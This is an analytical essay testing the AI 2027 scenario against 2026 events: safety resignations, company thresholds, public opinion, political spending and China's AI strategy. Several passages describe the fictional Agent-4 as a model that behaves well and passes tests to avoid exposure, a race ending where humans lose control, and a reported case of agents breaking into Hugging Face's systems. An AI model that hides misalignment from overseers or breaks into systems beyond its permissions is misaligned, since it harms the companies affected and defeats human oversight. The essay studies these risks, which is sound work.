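Anthropic has treated public dissent differently from OpenBrain, where a safety sympathiser who publicly warned of extinction would have lost his clearance. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The Center for AI Safety's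 *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk.

### Do leaders override the safety team?

In the scenario's April 2027, OpenBrain's leaders believe that they have a team working on safety, that the current techniques seem to work, and that anyone who disagrees must prove it. When a model misbehaves, the company patches the behaviour without knowing whether it has fixed the cause. In the silo, capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by 14 to 1. Even in the slowdown ending, the leaders shut Agent-4 down only after seeing what a footnote calls "far more than enough evidence for most people".

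OpenAI's history gives some support to this picture. The company has closed several safety teams, according to The Next Web. Superalignment, which was meant to work out how to control superhuman AI, began in 2023 with a promise of 20% of the company's computing power and ended in May 2024, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, and Mission Alignment closed in February 2026 after sixteen months. The work may have continued, since a company can move researchers to other teams. But teams this short-lived are in a weak position to tell the chief executive to shelve a model.

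David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on how decisions get made. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that these failures grow as the models become more capable. His main example was a swarm of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

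Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He doubts that particular rules or new laws would be enough. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices and slows down when it needs to.

OpenAI recently stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, besides shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The News International. If that is right, a leading company did roughly what OpenBrain's safety team asks for in AI 2027, during a close race and without a government order.

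OpenAI's decision to shelve a release is still weak evidence about what OpenBrain would do with Agent-4. OpenAI had direct proof of misbehavior, because its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenBrain's leaders have only odd test results and some suspicious readings from inside the model, and Agent-4 has been careful to harm nobody. Shelving a release is also a smaller sacrifice than giving up internal use of a model that does most of the company's research, and OpenAI had a stronger model on sale within about two months.

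Coxon's account supports the opposite conclusion from Robinson's. He told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. He gave up a good deal to say this, because he left after four months and his shares would have started to vest after six, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

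The evidence from 2026 shows that leaders sometimes stop when a model has visibly done damage. Nobody has yet seen what they do when a model worth billions of dollars to their research looks suspicious but has done nothing wrong. In the scenario, the company retrains Agent-4, watches the warning signs disappear and carries on. This is believable, mostly because of the habit Robinson describes of fixing problems after they appear.

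### What happens when a company meets its own threshold?

Written rules are supposed to help with this, because a company can decide in advance what it will treat as dangerous. The closest real case is Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended IPO filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

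METR had just concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, and Cotra had argued that the company was already past the threshold. In its wording, the company concedes that it has reached the threshold, but not that Cotra was right about the models it already had.

Meeting the threshold led Anthropic to make a disclosure, but not to slow or halt its research. By 5 December, it was testing an unreleased model that could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. A sceptic could fairly say that OpenBrain would also have carried on, but OpenBrain never makes a similar disclosure to the public. Outsiders learn from a newspaper how Agent-4 is changing the pace of research.

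The place where Anthropic made its announcement suggests why. A company that sells shares can be sued by investors it has misled. In AI 2027, OpenBrain helps lead the stock market's rise in 2026, so it presumably has public shareholders too, but the scenario never describes what it tells them. Securities law wouldn't force OpenBrain to publish a safety memo, and the government could classify some of the details. But OpenBrain would still take a legal risk if it kept selling shares while saying nothing about a flagship model that its own safety team wanted to shelve.

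### Would the public learn everything from one leak?

In the scenario, a whistleblower leaks a document to the *New York Times*, and the public has never heard of Agent-4. In 2026 the warnings came sooner, one after another. Coxon stated an opinion under his own name without leaking anything, and his post had over 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had said much the same before without getting anything like this response. The News International notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, put the chance of extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%.

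Within a week of Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented a plan for more cautious AI development. At the end of September, the heads of AI companies met President Trump and signed a hastily written, non-binding promise to adopt more safety measures, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, 2026, *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*).

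Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore seem to have overestimated how much secret evidence a warning needs, and may have underestimated how often the models' own actions would expose them. Hugging Face found out about OpenAI's agents without a whistleblower. Agent-4 avoids this kind of exposure by staying in its datacentre and behaving well, so there are no victims to complain. With a model like that, a leak from inside might be the only way for the public to find out, and the dismissals at OpenAI show that the leaker could be fired.

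A public that has heard a year of warnings may also react differently to the memo. Some people would find it easier to believe, but others would have stopped listening, as happens in the race ending, when the people who predicted disaster become a joke because it hasn't come.

Someone also has to write the memo. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the companies would lose these employees without purging them, and a future Agent-4 might pass its tests because nobody cared enough to add the noise. However, the slowdown ending depends on several dozen alignment researchers from outside OpenBrain, who bring five times as much expertise to the problem. For that to happen, those researchers must already be working elsewhere. Bengio's advice would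 therefore help if companies or governments later let the outsiders in, but would otherwise do harm.

### Is OpenBrain just OpenAI?

The blogger SE Gyges thinks AI 2027 generalises from one company. OpenBrain is OpenAI, and the authors who used to work there have kept most of its assumptions, including the belief that computing power decides everything. To Gyges, the plot also reads like a pitch for OpenAI. OpenBrain's American rivals fade away, and in the slowdown ending the government closes their projects and gives OpenBrain their chips and staff. The Chinese AI always turns out to be misaligned, while an American one might be safe, so caring about safety becomes the same as wanting America to win. The remedy is for managers to listen to the safety team a little more, which Gyges calls "an incredibly weak ask" for something that could kill everyone.

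A reader who goes by S.K. answered these points, noting that AI 2027 expresses the hope that its story won't come true and that Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of his concerns about safety. S.K. also argued that the plot would work just as well with another company in the lead. In S.K.'s view, the important question is whether the first superintelligence is aligned, and a Chinese monopolist would face the same problem. Gyges replied that someone can leave a company over one serious disagreement and still share most of its outlook. Gyges also argued that Google would behave quite differently, and would be much more likely to use a greatly improved model internally and less likely to sell it directly to the public.

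The charge that AI 2027 is advertising isn't convincing. OpenBrain's product kills almost everyone in one ending, and the company's leaders are portrayed unfavourably in both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had also been willing to give up most of his family's wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI, his former employer, which would be unusual for someone promoting it.

Gyges's point about generalising is stronger. OpenBrain resembles OpenAI in that its staff rally behind their chief executive, its safety team struggles to be heard, and it fixes problems after they appear. Anthropic, by contrast, has let a senior researcher talk openly about extinction, given METR access and, in its fight with the Pentagon, refused the government despite serious consequences for itself. Google has other large businesses, so it could hide a model for longer than a company that needs the revenue. S.K.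 is right that the plot still works with a different company, but the odds of each step change. AI 2027 would be more useful if it described how the vote on Agent-4 would go at each of the three companies.

### Is a pause harder when several companies are close together?

A company with a clear lead can pause AI development for as long as that lead lasts and still be ahead when it restarts. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could pause for about six months before an American rival caught up, so its only immediate competitor in October 2027 is DeepCent, which is two months behind. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are within two months of each other, any one of them that pauses could fall behind another American company, whatever China does.

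The three companies would have to stop together. If each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three would agree is only 34%. Conditional promises could raise that chance, since a company that won't stop alone might stop if the other two did. But each would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could violate antitrust law. September's promise at the White House was non-binding, so it solves neither problem.

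But a close race would make the evidence easier to judge. Only OpenBrain has a model like Agent-4, so nobody else can repeat the safety team's tests. Three companies with similar models could each add noise to their model and see whether it got better at alignment work. If all three models improved, the result would no longer look like one company's training mistake, and a sceptical executive would find it much harder to call the case circumstantial. A worried researcher could also move to a more careful competitor and still have a frontier model to study.

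Having a single leading company also makes the outcome depend on very few people. In AI 2027, humanity survives if two members of the Oversight Committee switch sides, turning a 6–4 vote for Agent-4 into a 6–4 vote against it. With three companies, no two people could stop the race, so a voluntary pause would be less likely. A law covering all three would remove each company's fear of being overtaken by a domestic rival, and a pause under it wouldn't depend on one company's leaders staying worried.

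OpenAI's decision to hold back in September is the closest thing so far to a test of slowing down. Anthropic's internal model found its algorithm for the logic problem less than three weeks later, and OpenAI published its own refutation ten days after that. Evidently one company could slow down for a few weeks and remain competitive, but competition in the field continued at the same pace.

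## Would public hostility change policy?

If competing companies are unlikely to pause by themselves, voters might make them. Most Americans in AI 2027 would like to force a pause, but their hostility changes very little. In the slowdown ending, public pressure after the leak helps persuade the Oversight Committee to reassess Agent-4. In the race ending, most Americans support negotiating with China by a month after the leak, but the President carries on regardless.

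The two endings diverge only when the Committee votes, so the same leak, subpoenas and public outrage come before both votes, yet the Committee votes the way the public wants in only one. In effect, AI 2027 treats public pressure as strong enough to make the vote close but too weak to settle it.

In the slowdown ending, public opinion matters again in 2028, when it is one of several reasons for the treaty with China. It also shapes the election campaign, in which every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders. But the candidates also all promise some mixture of beating China and staying safe, so people who just want AI to stop have no one to vote for.

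### Disliking AI and voting on it

A government has much more reason to act on an opinion if voters will punish it for doing nothing, so an issue's salience, or how much people care about it, matters as well as which side they take. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. When both changed, policy moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often on salient issues. Some of this agreement may come from politicians leading opinion instead of following it.

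Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) were more pessimistic. Across 1,779 proposed policy changes, they found that ordinary citizens had almost no independent influence once they accounted for the preferences of the wealthy and organised interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans usually want the same things, so the public often gets its way anyway. The study's more important finding for AI is that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. A public that wants American companies to slow down probably needs a new law, while the companies can train a more capable model without one.

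The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses usually win on technical issues that voters ignore, because legislators depend on their expertise. Businesses lose much of this advantage once voters pay attention.

A rough calculation shows how much salience could matter. In October 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Suppose that the voters who care most about AI also divide eight to one, that a tenth of them would switch parties over it, and that only one candidate promises to slow it down. If these voters are a share *s* of the electorate, the gap between the candidates changes by:

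2 × *s* × 0.1 × (8 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.16 × *s*

If *s* is 1%, the gap changes by less than 0.2 percentage points, which hardly any politician would notice. If *s* is 20%, as in AI 2027 after the leak, the gap changes by about 3 points, enough to decide many close seats. But if both candidates make the same promises, as they do in the scenario, the gap doesn't change.

### How hostile is the public?

Americans are already quite hostile to AI. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

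These polls measure opinion of AI in general, while OpenBrain's net approval of −35% is for one company. People can dislike AI and still like the company that makes their chatbot, so the polls support the scenario's picture of an unpopular industry but not the exact figure for OpenBrain.

Salience is much lower. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. It has no separate category for AI, and the closest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", stood at 1% in autumn 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. In most of the preceding months it had rounded to zero. These figures may understate concern about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to it might just say "unemployment" or "the economy", but 1% is still far below 20%.

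In AI 2027, AI tops Gallup's list of the nation's problems for the first time, with 20%. That share would not have been enough in 2026. According to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, immigration reached 20% in February but came second to government and poor leadership, at 29%. Government was still at 26% in the autumn. A White House can tolerate an issue in second place for a long time, especially if the voters who care about it mostly belong to the other party.

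The share of Americans who name AI as the country's most important problem could jump to 20% by October 2027, as it does in the scenario. Almost nobody named terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, but 46% did the following month. The share naming the coronavirus rose from almost nothing to 45% in the spring of 2020. But those events had killed thousands of people or closed schools, whereas the leaked memo describes a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

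A milder test came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction went viral. Just before November's midterm elections, respondents to an AP-NORC survey still put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). A frightening story can evidently reach a huge audience without changing what people vote on. The scenario's leak might do more, because it comes after a summer in which companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers, so many readers would already have a personal reason to be angry.

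### Protests and datacentres

The 10,000-person protest in Washington is one of AI 2027's few claims about the public that are already due. With less than a month of 2026 left, there has been no known anti-AI protest there close to that size. Activists have mostly protested where the industry works. On 17 September, for example, they held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

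The scenario's prediction of a 10,000-person protest in Washington looks wrong, though the error seems minor. Several hundred thousand people came to the city for the Women's March in 2017, so 10,000 would have been small by Washington's standards. A single march is also a poor measure of a movement, which needs members who keep turning up.

Opposition to datacentres has had more practical effect. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI datacentre in their area, and 48% oppose it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Another poll, which EconoTimes cited just before the midterms, put opposition at 72%.

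People can organise against a datacentre much more easily than against superintelligence. The neighbours know where the building would go, they worry about their own electricity bills, and they can complain to local officials who need their votes. An issue that ranks low in national polls can therefore decide a county election. This helps explain why New York's legislature could pass a moratorium on datacentres while Congress could not agree on limits for AI models.

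AI 2027 has OpenBrain at least double its datacentres during 2026 but never mentions a local fight over any of them. However, many people who object to a datacentre may be happy for a company to build it in another state, which is all OpenBrain needs in the scenario.

### Are white-collar workers losing their jobs?

Job losses are the most obvious way AI could become a prominent issue. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

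The report names AI only as a possible cause. Its figure of 1.5 million assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do little office work unaided. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, though AI more plausibly explains the later part of the decline than the start.

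The figure of 1.5 million is fairly large even by the scenario's standards. It is nearly 1% of the American labour force of about 170 million, and in AI 2027 unemployment rises by 1% in the year to October 2027. But the two figures aren't equivalent, because a graduate who can't find an office job may take another kind of job or stay in education, and wouldn't count as unemployed in either case.

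The jobs are missing because companies hired fewer people, not because they laid workers off. This probably makes the losses matter less politically. A factory closure gives several hundred people the same grievance on the same day, and they already know each other. Graduates whose applications go unanswered may not know whether AI had anything to do with it, and they have no workplace in which to organise.

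The share of U.S. workers who fear that technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27%, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Nearly three quarters don't have this fear, including many who presumably think AI is moving too fast. If AI starts to take the jobs of people who now feel safe, it could quickly become a more important issue to the public.

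### The midterms and the industry's money

Gallup found that voters' main priorities in the midterms were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, rather than AI (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Pew also found that the economy was the top issue among voters of both parties, and that clear majorities of both said the future of democracy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

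Senior congressional staff expected this. In Punchbowl News' survey *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), each chose the three issues that would matter most to voters. 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and only 6% chose AI or datacentres. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers on AI. Legislators have to rely on such guesses about voters' priorities, so AI's low salience affects them well before election day. The election may still change AI policy, because Democrats will control the committees from January, but they didn't win them by promising to slow AI down.

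The AI industry, by contrast, cared a great deal about the election. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It spent millions against candidates who had regulated AI or tried to, according to the newsletter Obsolete. One target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the group $25 million, the same amount he had given Donald Trump's super PAC the year before.

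Leading the Future resembles an earlier super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry, and some of the same people were involved in both. The crypto group attacked politicians on whichever subject would hurt them most, and its advertisements never mentioned crypto. This is an effective way to spend money when voters give an issue little weight. The AI industry doesn't have to persuade anyone to like AI if it can defeat a critic by talking about crime or taxes, and other legislators will notice the defeat.

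A sister organisation, Build American AI, tried to influence the public more directly. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. In AI 2027, Chinese and Russian bots encourage Americans to hate AI, and after the leak the tech industry insists that there is an arms race and America has to be first. The slowdown ending also has a covert American effort to improve AI's image, but it uses the public version of Safer-4 instead of paid influencers.

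It isn't clear how far OpenAI is responsible for this. The company says it has funded neither group, that Brockman gave the money personally, and that no outside group represents its views. The policy specialist Dave Kasten replied that congressional offices routinely describe Leading the Future's aims as OpenAI's, because the company's executives fund the group.

AI companies also disagree about AI policy. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. AI 2027 misses this division almost entirely. Its trailing companies ask the government for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but nobody spends money to change who is in government.

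Political spending works best for the side trying to block a law. The industry did badly when it needed a new law to override the states, but it can block a law on training runs by frightening a few members of one committee.

### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that stories about AI risk leave out most of the conflict a real society would go through. He mainly criticises two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which people lose control of the economy, culture and the state. The feedback loops in both scenarios only make the danger worse, and nobody notices what is happening and organises to stop it.

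Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic because people act on their own interpretation of a technology. He expects some to see AI as a threat to their livelihoods and form movements against it, as the Luddites, English textile workers, did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. He expects others to depend on AI for income or companionship and organise to defend it. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" who define themselves against each other, and thinks the conflict could turn violent.

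Public hostility could change policy before AI becomes very capable. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which expectations of advanced AI provoke reactions strong enough to change how AI develops. If enough people believe that superintelligence is coming and act to prevent it, they could make the prediction false.

Only some of these objections work against AI 2027:

| Objection | Does it apply to AI 2027? |
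|---|---|
| The public is passive | Partly. People protest and Congress responds, but no lasting movement forms |
| Society's reactions only ever increase the danger | No. Public pressure helps stop Agent-4 in the slowdown ending |
| AI spreads in the same way everywhere | No. Jedlička says the scenario's rivalry between the US and China may be closer to reality |
| Nobody organises to defend AI | Mostly. Companies lobby, but people who depend on AI have no political role |
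| Expecting advanced AI has no effect until it arrives | Partly. Governments race because they expect superintelligence, but the public reacts mostly to jobs and the leak |

AI 2027's most serious omission is a public movement. After the leak, some people want AI shut down, some want to race faster, and others talk about a basic income or open-source models, but nobody turns this anger into a single demand. A union might. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, and Jedlička points out that many of the workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. But the writers' strike lasted 148 days, and a strike of that length starting in May 2027 would end after Agent-4 arrives in the scenario.

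AI's defenders could organise faster, because they are already using the product. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had become attached to it complained so loudly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. By July 2027 in AI 2027, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. If the Committee voted to shut that AI down, it would probably hear from them, yet the scenario never mentions them again. (Agent-4 itself is an internal model, so few of them would miss it.)

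AI 2027 also makes public anger fade too easily. In the race ending, the country goes from a massive backlash in October 2027 to a holiday season of "incredible optimism" in December, before Agent-5 is available to the public. In the slowdown ending, similar anger lasts into the following summer. In both, people later lose their jobs and are happy about it because AI manages the transition so well. Generous payments would certainly help, but some people would resent depending on an AI however well it treated them. Jedlička cites research on reactance, the tendency to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom.

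The best defence of the scenario against Jedlička's argument is its speed. Gradual disempowerment could take decades, which is enough time for unions, parties and churches to take sides. In AI 2027, nine months pass between Agent-2 and the vote on Agent-4, and the public learns about Agent-4 only at the very end. The idea of a social singularity partly answers this, since people can start organising before the technology exists, and some have. But by December 2026 they hadn't redirected the development of frontier AI, so Jedlička's threshold was still some way off.

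His argument is also hard to test, because he says that an upheaval could stop AI, change its direction or strengthen the people already in charge, and that nobody can predict when it will come. In his own example, the Luddites resisted, but the British government sent in the army, Parliament made breaking the machines a capital crime in 1812, and the factories kept their looms. A society full of conflict can still reach the outcome in AI 2027's race ending.

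### How long can an unpopular technology keep advancing?

AI can keep developing rapidly for years when many people dislike it but few consider it a priority. This has already happened. In 2023 Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and companies have since built far more capable models with little interference from the federal government. Many people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast also use it at work. They can sincerely hold that opinion and still vote based on food prices.

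Public hostility might not change policy even if AI became a more important issue to voters. Around 90% of Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers in early 2013, a few months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut. The Senate bill got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents among the public were fewer, but they were well organised and much more likely to choose candidates based on the issue.

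The closest precedent for the President's refusal to negotiate with China is probably President Reagan's rejection of the nuclear freeze. In the early 1980s about 70% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, and in June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated for it in New York. Reagan later softened his language and in 1987 signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, but even if they deserve a lot, the treaty came five years after the demonstration. In the race ending, the public has a few weeks before humans lose any realistic chance of control.

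So the assumption that public hostility achieves little is quite plausible on the scenario's timeline, but less so if AI develops more slowly. Each extra year allows more layoffs, more accidents and perhaps another election, and gives legislators time to prepare a bill. The Patriot Act became law within 45 days of the attacks of September 2001, partly because officials had already drafted much of it. If Congress acted equally fast after the leak in October 2027, and the President agreed to sign, the law would take effect in late November or early December. In the race ending, OpenBrain is already using Agent-5 by then.

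## Would China and other countries act as the scenario says?

In the scenario's September 2027, OpenBrain's leaders take the worries about Agent-4 seriously but won't shelve the model, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Fear of China is the main reason given against every pause in AI 2027. Even if the timeline is right, it is an open question whether China would be that close and whether Washington would refuse to negotiate with it.

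In AI 2027, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, when the General Secretary commits fully to AI. He first makes Chinese companies share information. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights and splitting work between their datacentres, and the best researchers later move to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027, even with the stolen Agent-2, DeepCent has half OpenBrain's compute and is progressing half as fast, so China has an obvious interest in the arms control treaty that the US government refuses.

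### Has Beijing merged its AI companies?

As far as outsiders can tell, China had not merged its AI companies by December 2026. Two leading ones, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January, which would be odd for Beijing to allow if it meant to nationalise them within months. They and their rivals still set their own goals. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Chinese companies as constrained and prodded by the party-state but not fully controlled by it.

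The scenario's General Secretary ignores AI until hawks in the Party change his mind. Xi Jinping took an interest earlier than that, and has twice chaired Politburo study sessions on AI. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an article by the head of a state research academy in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, relays his view that developing AI is a strategic question for China. Xi evidently thought AI mattered a great deal and still left its development to competing companies.

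A merger of China's best researchers would be hard to hide, but the scenario's first step, an arrangement to share ideas, could easily be secret. It might also be unnecessary, because many Chinese companies already publish their models' weights and papers on how they trained them. That gives their competitors, and everyone else, much of what DeepCent's partners share with each other. An order from Beijing to stop publishing would be a good early sign of the centralisation in AI 2027.

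Beijing's AI plans for the coming year focus on regulation. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Officials are therefore planning on there still being an industry to regulate, though a government can write safety rules and race at the same time, and rules that make companies report to officials would help if the government later wanted to take those companies over.

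### Theft and copying

In the scenario, China doesn't steal Agent-2 until February 2027, and there is no public evidence so far that it has stolen the weights of a leading American model. It has obtained less valuable secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and datacentres while working with companies in China. His case resembles the scenario's "constant low-level poaching" of secrets more than the theft of Agent-2's weights, a file several terabytes in size.

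Chinese companies have also learned from American models by distillation, training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation doesn't require spies, but it only works on a model that outsiders can question. In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, so DeepCent can't distil it and has more reason to steal it.

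The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. The best Chinese models, most of them open-weight (anyone can download them), were still some months behind at the end of the year. This fits DeepCent's six-month lag in mid-2026 quite well. However, Epoch AI could compare only public models, and the gap between internal ones may be larger.

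Faster American research should widen the gap with China. Suppose China starts seven months behind and continues at the old pace, while American companies go twice as fast. After a year, the American companies have made progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace, and China has made 12 months' worth. China is then where the American companies were nine and a half months earlier.

China's theft of OpenBrain's model matters more than Max Harms allows. He argued that the story could work without it, because the US government might be alarmed anyway. That is fair for February, but by October the argument against shelving Agent-4 depends on DeepCent being only two months behind, and DeepCent owes much of its position to the stolen model. If DeepCent were nine months behind, OpenBrain could shelve Agent-4 for the winter and probably still be ahead in spring.

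Other leaks would also help China. Contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argue that AI knowledge leaks too easily for anyone to keep a lead for long, because others quickly copy and distil it. This was probably true of public models in 2026, but it is less clearly true of OpenBrain in August 2027. By then the company keeps its best model in-house and has closed many of its datacentres' high-speed connections, and the government wiretaps its staff.

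### Chips that China didn't buy

AI 2027 expects China's stock of AI chips to double in the year to mid-2026, from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s to 3 million. A footnote divides the new chips by source:

| Source | Number of chips | Worth in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910C, made in China | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Weaker Nvidia chips, bought legally | About 1 million | 250,000 |

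Each of the legal chips is worth only a quarter of an H100. In reality, the US has licensed sales of the H200, which has about the same raw processing power as an H100 and better memory. A million H200s would have been worth four times as much as the legal imports in the table, and replacing those imports with them would have raised the year's total from 1.5 million to 2.25 million. The American government was therefore willing to let China buy more computing power than the scenario assumes.

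China seems not to have wanted many H200 chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report from 21 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for them as China tried to build up its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. Bessent had a political interest in making the sales sound harmless. But if he is right, China gave up computing power it could have had at once so that it would depend less on American suppliers later, which a leadership that expected superintelligence within two years would surely not have done.

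American policy on chip sales to China has moved back and forth. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic released a report during Trump's meeting with Xi in May, warning that Chinese companies could cut the gap to a few months through loopholes in export controls, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed some chip sales, but said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. On 16 November, after spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas datacentres where Chinese customers rent chips. In the scenario, the White House takes a similar step in August 2027.

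### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, thinks the race is largely an American story. In his paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he objects in particular to the idea that the US and China are both racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could dominate everyone else. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy built around long-term development.

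China's published targets support him. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, called for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are goals for factories, hospitals and offices, and China could meet them with models well behind the frontier. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng also recommends using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A country wins that kind of race through market share, and an American lead of a few months wouldn't end it.

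Ó hÉigeartaigh also asks who benefits from the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, follows the claim about China through newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, used it in an essay against AI safety regulation that called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Lobbyists also used it in the campaign to block state AI laws. This is a reason to check the claim, though a self-serving argument can still be true.

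Some Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that Alibaba's public embrace of superintelligence challenges the view that China cares only about practical uses. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet what might come after it, and warns that this could change fast.

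The main disagreement is about why China emphasises adoption. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations leaves open whether China does so "by choice or by necessity". If the reason is that China lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, it might join the race as soon as it gets them. China's weak demand for H200s is evidence that the emphasis is a choice, but buyers might also prefer to wait for domestic chips because they expect Washington to change the rules again.

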